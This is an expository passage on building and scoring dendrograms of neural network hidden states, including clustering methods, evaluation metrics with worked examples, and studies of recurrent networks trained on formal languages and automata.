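Cutting the tree into K groups means undoing the last K − 1 merges. Hawasly and colleagues used K = 600 because an earlier study found that 600 to 1,000 groups gave a reasonable level of detail for BERT. That study also tried two standard ways of choosing K from the data and found them inconsistent. Using the same K for every layer makes the layers easier to compare, but the cut produces 600 groups even if the states don't form distinct clusters.

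When the tree is cut at a fixed height, the data determine the number of groups. A height is meaningful only for a particular linkage and vector scale. For the five numbers, a cut at 2.5 gives two groups with single linkage and three with complete linkage. The vectors in GPT-2 grow several times longer across its layers, so one height won't work for every layer unless the researcher rescales the states first.

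Both rules cut every branch of the tree at the same height. Dynamic tree cutting, developed for gene activity data, can cut each branch at a different height. It works up from the leaves and accepts a branch as a group if the branch has enough members, a tight core, and a clear gap between that core and the point where the branch joins its neighbours. This suits hidden states if some groups are more spread out than others, for example if the names of months lie close together and verbs are widely scattered. The user has to set the minimum group size and how readily the method splits branches, and both settings affect the number of groups.

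Density-based pruning, best known from the algorithm HDBSCAN, modifies single-linkage clustering to correct for chaining. It first finds the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is large in sparse regions. It then replaces the distance between two points with the largest of their actual distance and the two points' k-th-neighbour distances. This pushes stray points away from dense groups. After building the single-linkage tree from these new distances, the algorithm works down from the top and counts a split only if both sides have a minimum number of members. If one side is too small, its points drop out of the group. Finally, the algorithm selects the groups that persist over the widest range of densities and labels the remaining points as noise.

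With k = 1 and a minimum size of two, the five numbers keep their original single-linkage tree. As the distance threshold falls, 9.3 drops out at 3, 6.3 at 2.2 and 4.1 at 2.1. Each drops out alone, so the method never finds two groups, which fits these data. With hidden states, however, the method can label many tokens as noise, and a score calculated only on the remaining tokens may overstate the quality of the whole clustering.

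### Memory and time

The number of distances among n tokens is n(n − 1)/2. For 100,000 tokens:

- pairs: 100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 billion
- memory for the distances, at 8 bytes each: about 40 GB
- memory for the states, with 2,048 numbers of 4 bytes each: about 0.8 GB

Ten times as many tokens would need a hundred times as much memory for the distances, or 4,000 GB. Storing each distance in 4 bytes only halves these figures. Yu and colleagues report that hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens. Hawasly and colleagues, with a limit of 500 GB, ran it on samples of up to 245,000 tokens.

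With some linkages, the program doesn't have to store the distances. Murtagh and Legendre explain that a program for Ward's linkage can store the mean of each group and calculate distances from the means as needed. Murtagh and Contreras describe a fast way to find the merges. The program starts at any group, moves to its nearest neighbour, then to that group's nearest neighbour, and repeats this until two groups are each other's nearest. It merges those two and continues from there. For linkages without inversions, this gives the same tree as the standard algorithm, and with Ward's linkage the memory grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The time still grows with the square of that number, so a million tokens would take about a hundred times as long as 100,000.

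### Substitutes for large samples

K-means starts from K central points, assigns every state to the nearest one, moves each central point to the mean of its states, and repeats until nothing changes. It never compares the states with one another. Yu and colleagues used it to cluster 500,000 states in about seven minutes. The result depends on the starting points, so Hawasly and colleagues ran it ten times for each clustering. On equal samples, they found that k-means groups matched linguistic labels at least as well as groups from Ward's linkage.

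K-means groups need not be nested, so the groups for K = 3 may not lie inside the groups for K = 2. For the five numbers, the best division into two, meaning the one with the smallest total squared distance from the group means, is {0, 2, 4.1} and {6.3, 9.3}. The best division into three is {0, 2}, {4.1, 6.3} and {9.3}. The group {4.1, 6.3} takes one member from each of the earlier groups, so no tree can contain both divisions. Requiring nested groups can therefore make a division worse. Ward's tree divides the numbers into {0, 2} and {4.1, 6.3, 9.3}, with a total of 15.6, compared with the best possible total of 12.9.

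The Leaders algorithm keeps only the upper part of the tree. In its usual form, it goes through the states once. A state within a chosen distance of an existing leader joins that leader's group, and any other state becomes the leader of a new group. The algorithm then replaces each group with its mean, and ordinary hierarchical clustering builds a tree from the means. This tree doesn't show how the states within a group are related.

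The part that remains depends on the order of the data. With a threshold of 2.15 and the five numbers in ascending order, 2 joins 0, and the other three become leaders. Average linkage on the means then separates {0, 2} from the rest, as before. If 2 comes first, both 0 and 4.1 join it, and the top split becomes {0, 2, 4.1} against {6.3, 9.3}. Hawasly and colleagues warn that the result is not equivalent to clustering the original states. They adjusted the threshold until the means fitted into memory, which is practical but gives no basis for deciding how similar two tokens should be to count as one.

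Yu and colleagues' own method learns a codebook, a fixed number of vectors that each represent a group. A small network, the encoder, transforms each hidden state, and the method assigns the result to the nearest codebook vector. A second small network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the original state from that vector alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps the encoder's outputs close to their assigned vectors, while each codebook vector follows a moving average of the states assigned to it. Because the method processes states in small batches, it needed only 2.5 GB of memory and about nine minutes for 500,000 states.

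A codebook's groups are not nested either. The codebook also measures distance after the encoder has transformed the states, so two tokens may share a group because of what the encoder learned rather than because the language model placed them close together. The authors used three random starting points to check how much the results varied.

A researcher can recover some nesting from k-means or a codebook by building a tree from the group means, as in the Leaders algorithm. The upper levels will look like any other dendrogram, but the method that formed the bottom groups did not test whether they fit into a hierarchy.

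### Settings to report

Another researcher needs the following details to rebuild a tree of hidden states:

- the exact model and version, the layer, and whether the vectors come from the residual stream, an attention output or a recurrent state
- the texts, and whether they began with a start marker
- how the study handled words split into several pieces
- whether a leaf is one token or an average, and how many occurrences went into each average
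- the number of leaves, the frequency limits, the random seed, and any tokens left out, such as first tokens and punctuation
- centring, standardising, scaling to length 1 and removal of directions, in the order applied, with the sample that supplied the means and standard deviations
- the average cosine of random pairs at that layer, and the share of the distance that comes from the largest few dimensions
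- the distance measure, the linkage, and the software with its version and, for Ward's linkage, whether the distances were squared
- the cutting rule and its settings, and whether the researcher chose them before or after seeing the labels
- for a substitute method, the number of groups or the threshold, the order of the data, and the number of restarts

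## Scoring a tree against known labels

After cutting a tree into groups, a researcher can compare the groups with reference labels, which are categories from outside the clustering, such as parts of speech. Several scores measure the match, and the same groups can score perfectly on one and very poorly on another.

### An example with 12 states

Suppose 12 hidden states represent 12 words: four animals (A1 to A4), four plants (P1 to P4) and four tools (T1 to T4). The clustering program builds the following tree:

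- A1 and A2 merge at height 1, A3 joins them at 2, and P4 joins at 3.
- P1 and P2 merge at height 1, P3 joins them at 2, and A4 joins at 3.
- T1 and T2 merge at height 1, as do T3 and T4, and the two pairs merge at 2.
- The two mixed groups of animals and plants merge at 6, and the tools join at 8.

A cut at height 4 gives three groups with two errors, since P4 is with the animals and A4 is with the plants. A cut at 2.5 gives five groups, because P4 and A4 now each form their own group. A cut below 1 leaves every state in its own group.

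### Purity and ambiguity

Purity is the share of states that have the most common label in their cluster:

purity = (1/N) × the sum, over clusters, of the largest label count in each

The three-way cut has a purity of (3 + 3 + 4)/12 = 0.83. Splitting a cluster never lowers purity, and putting each of the 12 states in its own cluster gives a purity of 1.

Purity also counts only the members of each cluster that have its most common label. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, compare two clusterings in which three of the five members of every cluster share a label. In one clustering, the other two members have two different labels, and in the other, they have the same label. Purity is 0.6 for both, even though the second clustering mixes fewer labels in each cluster.

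Ambiguity uses all the label counts. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, introduced it to compare clusters with the states of known automata. For a cluster k it is the entropy of the labels:

amb(k) = − Σ p(c|k) log p(c|k)

Here p(c|k) is the share of cluster k that has label c, and the base of the logarithm is the number of labels. The ambiguity is 0 if the cluster contains only one label and 1 if it contains all labels equally. In the three-way cut, the two mixed clusters each have an ambiguity of 0.51 and the tools cluster has 0, so the average is 0.34.

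The average can weight clusters equally or by size. If a clustering has one thoroughly mixed cluster of 100 states and nine clusters of one state each, its ambiguity is 0.10 with equal weights and 0.92 with weights by size. Both versions are 0 when every state has its own cluster, so the number of clusters has to be reported with the score. Muškardin and colleagues report that one method reached low ambiguity with up to 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 states.

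### V-measure and mutual information

Rosenberg and Hirschberg wanted a score that also penalises splitting a label across clusters. They combine two quantities:

homogeneity h = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

completeness c = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K)

V-measure = 2hc / (h + c)

H(C) is the entropy of the labels, and H(C|K) is the entropy that remains once we know a state's cluster. H(K) and H(K|C) are defined the same way, with clusters and labels swapped. Homogeneity is 1 if no cluster mixes labels, and completeness is 1 if no label spans two clusters. When all labels are equally common, homogeneity is 1 minus the size-weighted ambiguity. The formula for V weights homogeneity and completeness equally, but the paper also gives a version that favours one of them.

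For the three-way cut, homogeneity and completeness are both 0.66, so V is also 0.66. With 12 single-state clusters, homogeneity is 1 and completeness is 1 − log 4 / log 12 = 0.44, which gives V = 0.61.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) starts from the information that clusters and labels share, I = H(C) − H(C|K), and divides it by the average of the two entropies:

NMI = 2 I / (H(C) + H(K))

This always equals the V-measure above, since h = I / H(C) and c = I / H(K). Some programs use a different divisor. For the 12 single-state clusters, dividing by the geometric mean gives 0.66 instead of 0.61, and dividing by the smaller entropy gives 1, so an NMI is hard to interpret unless the divisor is stated.

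NMI, also called the V-measure, is barely higher for a good cut (0.66) than for no grouping at all (0.61). Unrelated labels score higher by chance when there are more clusters. If we shuffle the labels among the 12 states, NMI averages 0.21 for the three-way cut, 0.34 for the five-way cut and 0.61 for the 12 single states. Rosenberg and Hirschberg say that the V-measure does not depend on the number of clusters, which is true of the formula but not of these chance scores.

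### Corrections for chance

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of states and subtracts the number of matches expected from shuffled labels:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

- S is the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a label.
- E is the number expected by chance, which is (pairs sharing a label) × (pairs sharing a cluster) / (all pairs).
- M is the average of the number of pairs sharing a label and the number sharing a cluster.

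The 12 states form 66 pairs, and 18 of them share a label. In the three-way cut, 18 pairs share a cluster, and 12 pairs share both a label and a cluster. E is therefore 18 × 18 / 66 = 4.9, and ARI is (12 − 4.9)/(18 − 4.9) = 0.54. If each state is its own cluster, no pair shares a cluster, so S, E and ARI are all 0.

*Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) covers the same correction for mutual information. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the expected mutual information from both the top and the bottom of the NMI fraction. The table weights ambiguity by cluster size and uses the arithmetic mean for AMI.

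| Clusters | Purity | Ambiguity | NMI | NMI, shuffled labels | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, with two errors | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

ARI works well when the labeled groups are large and similar in size. It counts pairs of states, so a label with 100 states contributes 4,950 pairs and a label with 10 states contributes only 45. AMI is therefore the better choice when some labels are rare. Rosenberg and Hirschberg also object that the baseline ARI subtracts varies widely from one data set to another, so an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 may not mean the same improvement everywhere.

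### Scores for the whole tree

Dendrogram purity scores a tree without requiring a choice of cut. *An Online Hierarchical Algorithm for Extreme Clustering* (Kobren, Monath and colleagues, 2017) defines it using pairs of states that have the same label. For each pair, it takes the smallest branch containing both states and calculates the share of that branch's leaves with the pair's label. Dendrogram purity is the average of this share over all such pairs.

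In the example, 12 of the 18 same-label pairs meet in a branch that contains only their label, so each scores 1. The other six pair A4 with the other animals or P4 with the other plants. They meet at height 6, in a branch where four of the eight leaves have the pair's label, so each scores 0.5. Dendrogram purity is the mean score, (12 + 3)/18 = 0.83. With shuffled labels, this tree's purity averages 0.45, so chance level is well above 0.

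When a tree has many leaves, researchers estimate the average from a sample of pairs. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses 10,000 pairs. A score of 1 means that the states with each label form a branch containing no other states. Kobren and colleagues note that single, complete and average linkage all guarantee a score of 1 if states with the same label are always closer together than states with different labels. They don't expect real data to meet that condition.

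Dendrogram purity measures little of the hierarchy. *Objective-Based Hierarchical Clustering of Deep Embedding Vectors* (2020) points out that a tree can get a perfect score with an arbitrary arrangement above the labels. If A4 and P4 changed places in our tree, the score would be 1 whether the animals joined the plants first or the tools first. The same paper warns against using dendrogram purity when labels differ greatly in size, because it also averages over pairs.

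Checking the upper levels of the tree requires a reference taxonomy that groups the labels. Suppose it groups animals and plants as living things, and sets the distance between two words at 1 if they share a label, 2 for an animal and a plant, and 3 for a tool and a living thing. The researcher can then correlate these distances with the cophenetic distances, which are the heights at which pairs of words meet in the tree. Over the 66 pairs, the correlation is 0.85. The term "cophenetic correlation" usually refers to a different comparison, between the cophenetic distances and the distances used to build the tree.

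If the animal group had joined the tools at height 6 and the plants at 8, the three-way cut and every score based on it would be the same. Dendrogram purity would fall only from 0.83 to 0.78, but the correlation would fall to 0.53.

Even 0.53 overstates the match at the upper levels. A reference without any hierarchy, in which all words with different labels are equally far apart, has a correlation of 0.52 with this rearranged tree. Its correlation with the original tree is 0.69, so the taxonomy's hierarchy does improve the match there. The significance test in standard software is invalid for these correlations because it treats the 66 pairs as independent, although each state appears in 11 of them. The Mantel test avoids this by repeatedly shuffling the states' places in the taxonomy and recalculating the correlation.

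Another approach is to count the groups that appear as complete branches in both the taxonomy and the tree being scored. Our taxonomy has four groups below the top: animals, plants, tools and living things. The original tree contains two of them, the tools and the living things, and the rearranged tree contains only the tools. This count is easy to understand but strict, because one misplaced leaf can eliminate a group. The animal branch gets no credit even though three of its four members are animals.

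### A tree checked against an ontology

*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) compares trees with ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts that record which concepts are kinds of others. The trees are built from image-text encoders such as CLIP, which learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Their leaves are averages of these output vectors, not hidden states from partway through a sequence, but the scoring problems are the same.

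The authors tested 13 models on four image datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (10 and 100 everyday classes), CUB (200 bird species) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). Each leaf was one class, represented by the average vector of its training images, of its text descriptions, or of both. They built the trees with average linkage and cosine distance, and compared them with the general ontologies SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO.

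Their main score, hierarchical consistency, matches every branch to the most specific concept in the ontology that covers all its leaves. For each step down the tree, it then counts the ontology steps δ between the two matched concepts:

score of a step = min(1, 2/δ), or 0 if the ontology has no downward path

The tree's score is the average over all its steps. Trees from text descriptions scored only 0.015 higher on average than trees from images, with a standard deviation of 0.032.

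The study gives no random baseline for this score, and the formula suggests that one would be high. The leaves of a smaller branch all belong to the larger branch around it. In an ontology shaped like a strict tree, the concept for the larger branch therefore always lies above the concept for the smaller one or is the same, so no step can score 0. For example, take our 12 words and build a bad tree by merging A1 with T1 and then adding the other words one at a time. Every branch mixes tools with living things, so every branch matches the top concept. If we count a step between identical concepts as 1, as the formula implies, this tree scores 0.88. (The paper's own illustration gives 0 to a step from "canine" to "equine", which seems to rely on the names assigned to the branches instead.)

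The results for birds show the same weakness. With text descriptions as leaves, the models identified the right species in only 4% of images, yet the trees scored 0.98 against both SUMO and OpenCyc, possibly because both ontologies have few levels between "bird" and a species.

The choice of ontology also made more difference than the choice of model. Averages for the 13 models ranged from 0.77 to 0.79 against YAGO and from 0.86 to 0.89 against SUMO. This difference is visible because the paper reports results for all three ontologies.

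They also report a trade-off between classification accuracy and the plausibility of the trees. Across 156 experiments, accuracy had a correlation of −0.46 with consistency against SUMO and −0.30 with consistency against YAGO. But the experiments combine all four sets of classes, and differences between the sets could produce a negative correlation without a trade-off within any of them. For birds, consistency against SUMO was about 0.98 and accuracy was 49%, while for CIFAR-10 they were about 0.81 and 87%. With another score they tried, the correlation for YAGO was positive, at 0.39.

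The study does provide a baseline for tree edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and leaf renamings that turns one tree into another, divided by the number needed to delete the first tree and build the second from nothing. Random binary trees with the same leaves are about 0.35 apart when there are very few leaves and 0.54 apart with 1,000. A model's text and image trees were 0.56 to 0.65 apart on average, depending on the model. By this measure they were no more alike than random trees, which a reader could not tell from a distance of 0.6 without the baseline.

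Another test was whether each tree reflects the model's own decisions. Test images were sent down from the top of the tree, taking the branch with the closer vector at each split, and the accuracy was compared with that of choosing directly among all classes. The tree kept 94% of the direct accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 26% on ImageNet. So a tree of 1,000 classes can look sensible and still be a poor summary of how the model tells them apart.

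### Shuffling the labels

Permuting the labels gives a baseline for any score, including those with no formula for the value expected by chance. The researcher keeps the tree fixed, shuffles the labels among the leaves, recalculates the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels estimates how likely random labels are to match the tree that well.

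The example is small enough to count every case. There are 34,650 ways to distribute four labels of each kind over 12 states, and 294 of them (0.8%) fit the three-way cut at least as well as the real labels, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the match.

In a tree of tokens, the shuffle has to give all tokens of the same word the same label. Suppose each of the 12 words contributes 20 tokens, and a network keeps each word's tokens together but groups the words at random. Three groups of four words then have an average purity of 0.55. Shuffling the 240 token labels individually gives a baseline of only about 0.38, so the random grouping would appear to match the labels. Shuffling the labels by word gives the correct baseline of 0.55.

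A permutation test shows only that the tree and the labels are related. An untrained network can produce that relation too.

### Choosing cuts and label sets

In the table, the five-way cut does better than the three-way cut on every score. A researcher who calculates ARI at every height and reports the best would report the five-way cut's 0.74. The same search often gives a positive ARI even when the labels are shuffled. Shuffled labels have an average ARI of 0 at any fixed cut, but putting all 12 states in one group, or each in its own group, always scores exactly 0, so the best ARI across all cuts can never be negative.

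Trying many label sets has the same effect. If 20 label sets are unrelated to the tree and to one another, there is a 16% chance that at least one matches the tree as well as the real labels did above. With 100 sets, the chance is 57%. Linguistic resources make it easy to try many sets, since the same words can have labels for part of speech, animacy, frequency, length, topic and many other properties.

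The search can be less obvious. Schwalbe and colleagues compared three kinds of text description, partly by how well the resulting trees agreed with SUMO, and then used the one they chose in experiments that they also scored against SUMO. This probably inflated the scores only a little, since there were just three options, and they also report results for two other ontologies.

The simplest remedy is to fix the cutting rule and a short list of label sets in advance, and to report every result. If the cut must depend on labels, the researcher can choose it using half the words and score it on the other half. All tokens of a word should go in the same half, because otherwise the cut would be scored partly on words that were used to choose it.

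Researchers who want to try every cut and label set can include that search in the permutation test. They repeat the full search for each shuffle and keep only the best score, then compare the best score from the real labels with these shuffled scores. The shuffle keeps each word's labels together, so that related label sets, such as animacy and topic, remain related.

### Names and mismatches

Someone who names clusters by eye searches through many possible labels without writing them down, and tends to choose whichever fits best. A branch with "oak", "rose" and "cat" could be called living things, short words, or things found in a garden. Automatic naming has a similar problem. Schwalbe and colleagues gave each branch the closest dictionary entry that no other branch had taken, so every branch received a name whether or not a good one existed. In one of their trees, a branch containing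 "bird" and "deer" was named "avifaunal".

A branch's name is more convincing if it predicts members that the person who chose it has not seen. One person can write a name and a short rule after seeing half of the branch's words. A second person, who doesn't know the tree, applies the rule to the other half mixed with words from outside the branch. The second person's choices can be scored like any other set of labels.

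A tree may score low because it follows a distinction that the labels leave out, so a low score doesn't mean that the model has made a mistake. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, illustrate this with the classes frog, cat, dog and horse. A tree based on biology separates the frog from the three mammals, but a tree could also group the four by the typical background of their photographs. The second tree would score low against biological labels even if it matched the backgrounds perfectly.

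The authors regard grouping by background as a fault, which it is for a model meant to recognise animals. But that judgement depends on the model's purpose, so it can't be made from the score alone. If the researcher suspects that background explains the tree, the next step is to label the backgrounds and test those labels on classes other than the ones that raised the suspicion.

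## Tests on networks trained on known automata and grammars

Researchers can avoid the problem of incomplete labels by training a network on an artificial language they define themselves. They then know what a correct solution has to remember after every letter and can check the clusters against it.

Most of these languages come from finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and letter. It accepts a string if reading the string leaves it in a state marked as accepting. An automaton that accepts strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's needs only two states, "even" and "odd". The letter "a" switches between them, "b" changes nothing, and "even" is the accepting state.

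Many automata can accept the same language, but only one has the fewest states. In this minimal automaton, two strings lead to the same state exactly when, for every continuation, the automaton accepts both extended strings or rejects both. To label the hidden states, a researcher runs each string through the network and the minimal automaton, and pairs each hidden state with the automaton's state at the same point in the string.

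The definition also implies that a recurrent network without errors must produce different hidden states for strings that belong to different states of the minimal automaton. If two such strings produced exactly the same hidden state, the network would give the same answer for every continuation and would make mistakes on some of them. The network can still use many different vectors for one automaton state.

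### Nodes and paths in one tree

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, give the full account of the cluster trees that they first described in 1988. They used a small grammar from psychology experiments by Reber, with five letters and six nodes:

| Node | Possible next letters, with the node each leads to |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T → 1, P → 2 |
| 1 | S → 1, X → 3 |
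| 2 | T → 2, V → 4 |
| 3 | X → 2, S → 5 |
| 4 | P → 3, V → 5 |
| 5 | end of string |

"TXS" and "PTVV" are both correct strings. Every letter appears on two arrows, so the current letter alone doesn't identify the node. After the first X in "TXX", the next letter is X or S, but after the second X it is T or V.

An Elman network with three hidden units learned from 60,000 strings to predict the next letter. The researchers counted a string as accepted if the network gave every letter in it an activation above 0.3. The network accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings. Of 130,000 random strings, it accepted only the 260 that were grammatical.

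The tree was built from Euclidean distances and had one leaf per token. Its main branches corresponded to the nodes of the grammar, regardless of the current letter. For example, all tokens at node 5 were on one branch, although some were V's and others S's. Within that branch, strings that ended in VV, PS and SXS formed separate groups, so the hidden states also contained some information about the path, which the states of a finite automaton do not.

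The paper describes this close match with the grammar as the exception. In a network with 15 hidden units, the tokens at nodes 1, 2 and 3 split into separate clusters according to the arrow that had led there. Some networks with three hidden units did the opposite and developed almost identical states for nodes 1 and 3. Both nodes allow the same next letters, S and X, so separating them does little to help a network predict one letter ahead. But these networks could not distinguish the first occurrence of a letter from the second, so they could not predict what followed.

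Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared trees from different stages of training on a smaller version of the grammar. Before training, the tokens already formed groups by letter and path. After 100 passes through the training strings, letters with similar continuations had moved together and the differences between paths had almost disappeared. After about 700 passes, the S and the V that end a string were in one cluster, and the same letters earlier in a string were elsewhere. Training therefore added the grouping by what comes next.

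Another experiment shows that the choice of reference automaton matters. A 15-unit network learned from strings of at most eight letters. After "TSSXXV" both P and V can follow, but after "TSSSXXV" only V can, because a string that continued with P would exceed eight letters. The network learned this difference. Its activation for P was 0.54 after the shorter sequence and 0.02 after the longer one, and the tree of its hidden states separated early V's from late ones.

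The tree should be compared with the minimal automaton for the training strings, which may be larger than the grammar that generated them. Here, the length limit creates a different language, whose minimal automaton needs extra states to track length. Some of the splits that look like useless traces of the path under the six-node grammar are correct in that automaton. Others are incorrect, such as the division of final V tokens by path, since the string always ends there.

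### Merging automaton states

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, studied about 500 languages, each defined by a randomly generated pattern. For each language, they trained a recurrent network to accept or reject strings, using 1,000 examples. Half of the examples matched the pattern, and they made the other half by swapping or shuffling the letters of matching strings.

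They then trained classifiers, which they call decoders, to predict the automaton state from the hidden state. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Neither kind was very accurate, and accuracy was lower for automata with more states. The largest had 14.

The researchers suspected that the networks treated some automaton states as one. To find which ones, they tried merging every pair of automaton states, kept the merge that gave the highest decoding accuracy, and repeated this until two groups remained. They call the merged groups "superstates". The sequence of merges forms a dendrogram whose leaves are automaton states.

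Fewer categories are easier to predict, so accuracy rises with almost any merge. The researchers therefore compared their method with merging random pairs, and it did better. An invented example shows how to read this comparison. Suppose a decoder classifies 400 hidden states from four automaton states and makes 30 errors:

- 20 between states 1 and 2
- 6 between states 3 and 4
- 4 between states 2 and 3

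Accuracy is 92.5%. Merging states 1 and 2 removes 20 errors and raises it to 97.5%. Merging one of the six possible pairs at random removes five errors on average and gives 93.75%. The greedy method does better because the errors are unevenly spread across pairs. It would do so even if the confusions formed no hierarchy, so the comparison is only weak evidence for one.

In a language of simple email addresses, the first merges joined two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the merges mostly joined states for the same position in the string. The first few merges stayed consistent when the researchers changed the number of hidden units, so they are less likely to be accidents of one network.

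This hierarchy depends on labels throughout, because the decoder is trained on the automaton states and the method merges the labels that the decoder confuses. An ordinary dendrogram of hidden states uses only distances and might look quite different. For example, if two automaton states lie close together in the network but a linear decoder can easily separate them, the distance tree would join them early and the superstate tree would join them late.

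### Clustering without the labels

Muškardin and colleagues tested whether clustering can find the automaton states without labels, using 59 languages whose minimal automata had up to 12 states. Some were Moore machines, which give one of several outputs in each state instead of accepting or rejecting. The researchers trained four kinds of recurrent network on 50,000 strings per language, aiming for perfect validation accuracy three times in a row, and kept the 1,350 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy on further strings.

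The validation strings gave about 10,000 different hidden states per network. The researchers called a clustering perfect if its ambiguity was 0, meaning that no cluster mixed hidden states from different automaton states. In the table, n is the number of states in the minimal automaton. Mean shift moves cluster centres towards dense areas, and the user sets how large a region it considers. The mean shift row shows results for the smallest region size the researchers tried.

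| Method | Average number of clusters | Perfect results, out of 1,350 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on the labels | 8 | 1,235 (91%) |
| K-means, n clusters | 8.5 | 49 (4%) |
| K-means, 2n clusters | 16 | 209 (15%) |
| K-means, 4n clusters | 33 | 432 (32%) |
| K-means, 8n clusters | 67 | 783 (58%) |
| Mean shift | 391 | 1,331 (99%) |

Logistic regression draws flat boundaries between the classes, so its result shows that the automaton states usually occupy separate regions. The states still may not form clusters, because a flat boundary can also divide evenly spread points.

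Mean shift has the largest number of perfect results, but they are the least convincing. To save time, the researchers ran it on only about 2,500 hidden states, and its average cluster had about six members. They acknowledge that such clusterings hardly group anything and that this weakens their case.

K-means with 8n clusters is better evidence, because its clusters had about 150 members each. The method was still unreliable, with ambiguity averaging 0.018 but reaching 0.67 in the worst network. K-means worked best on gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are networks that learn how much of their old state to keep at each step.

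Ambiguity fell during training as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between the two of −0.87 for an Elman network and, for two gated designs, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. Any two quantities that change steadily over time will correlate strongly, whether or not one depends on the other. Still, the fall in ambiguity shows that training made the clusters match the automaton better, which the final scores alone cannot show.

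### Why n clusters are too few

The study includes a recipe for building a network that imitates any automaton without training, and this suggests why k-means needs so many clusters. The network has one hidden unit for each combination of a previous state and a letter. After each step, the unit for the latest combination is close to 1 and all others are close to −1. For the language with an even number of a's, this gives four groups of hidden states:

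- previously even, then "a": now odd
- previously even, then "b": now even
- previously odd, then "a": now even
- previously odd, then "b": now odd

Any two of the four groups differ by 2 in each of two units, so every pair is √8 ≈ 2.83 apart. K-means with four clusters can find the groups. With two clusters, it can divide them in seven ways. If the groups are the same size, all seven are equally good by the k-means criterion, but only one separates even from odd.

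In the dendrogram, too, all merges above the four groups happen at a height of 2.83 with single, complete or average linkage, so the upper part of the tree is arbitrary. The network solves its task perfectly and its states form tight clusters, but the distances between clusters don't show which ones belong to the same automaton state.

Trained networks may not follow this design, and their clusters may not be equally far apart. The poor result for n clusters fits the explanation, but k-means also does badly when clusters differ in size or shape. Muškardin and colleagues did not use a hierarchical method, so they tested whether the groups exist but not whether they are nested. One could score a tree of these clusters directly with dendrogram purity, using the automaton states as labels.

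The researchers also trained networks that started from the built-in solution with random noise added to the connections. Of the 95 that reached perfect accuracy, mean shift clustered 93 perfectly, with an average of 25 clusters. At the same setting, it found an average of 136 clusters in networks trained from scratch. Networks that solve the same task equally well can therefore differ greatly in how cleanly their hidden states cluster.

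### Coarser or finer than the automaton

The two large studies seem to disagree. Michalenko and colleagues conclude that networks merge states of the minimal automaton, while Muškardin and colleagues conclude that networks split them. The conclusions differ partly because the studies trained their networks differently and partly because their methods can detect different things.

| | Michalenko and colleagues | Muškardin and colleagues |
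|---|---|---|
| Training strings per language | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Aim of training | a threshold accuracy | perfect validation accuracy |
| Procedure | merge automaton states that a decoder confuses | cluster hidden states, mostly into more than n groups |
| Can it show that a network splits a state? | no, because all parts have the same label | yes |
| Can it show that a network mixes states? | yes | yes, through ambiguity or failed separation |

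A network that truly merged two states of the minimal automaton would make errors on some strings. A training set of 1,000 examples may contain few of the strings that distinguish the two states. Training on 50,000 examples with a stricter target makes the network more likely to keep them apart. Splitting a state causes no errors, so training doesn't remove the extra clusters.

Both effects can therefore occur in the same network. It may keep three versions of one state, depending on the previous letter, and merge two others that seldom need different answers. The results from Reber's grammar support this reading, since networks with 15 hidden units split nodes and networks with three sometimes merged them. Settling the question would require applying both methods to the same networks while varying only the number of training strings, which neither study did.

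### From clusters to an automaton

Researchers have also used clusters to extract an automaton from a network. Each cluster becomes a state. If the network moves from cluster 3 to cluster 7 after reading "a", the automaton gets an arrow labelled "a" from 3 to 7. A standard procedure called minimisation then merges equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if both accept or both reject, and if every letter takes them to equivalent states.

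Minimisation solves the problem of the four equidistant groups. The two groups for "now even" both accept, and any given letter takes both to the same group, so they merge. So do the two groups for "now odd". The automata that Muškardin and colleagues extracted from their perfect clusterings had too many states but minimised to the correct automaton. Minimisation bases its merges on how the states behave over time, which a dendrogram does not take into account.

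Kolen pointed out early on that extraction discards a hidden state's exact position when it replaces the state with its cluster, and that position may affect later steps. Members of one cluster can move to different clusters after the same letter. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) addresses this by splitting such clusters. It uses k-means on standardised activations, after tests of two density-based methods showed no clear benefit.

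Another approach is to make the network form clusters during training. In the early 1990s, Das and Mozer argued in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* that ordinary training does not push hidden states into natural clusters, and that the states often drift on long strings. Their network pulls each hidden state towards a set of learned centres before using it in the next step. The pull grows stronger as errors become rarer, until each state nearly coincides with one centre. On seven standard test languages, this network classified new strings more accurately than one whose states they clustered only after training.

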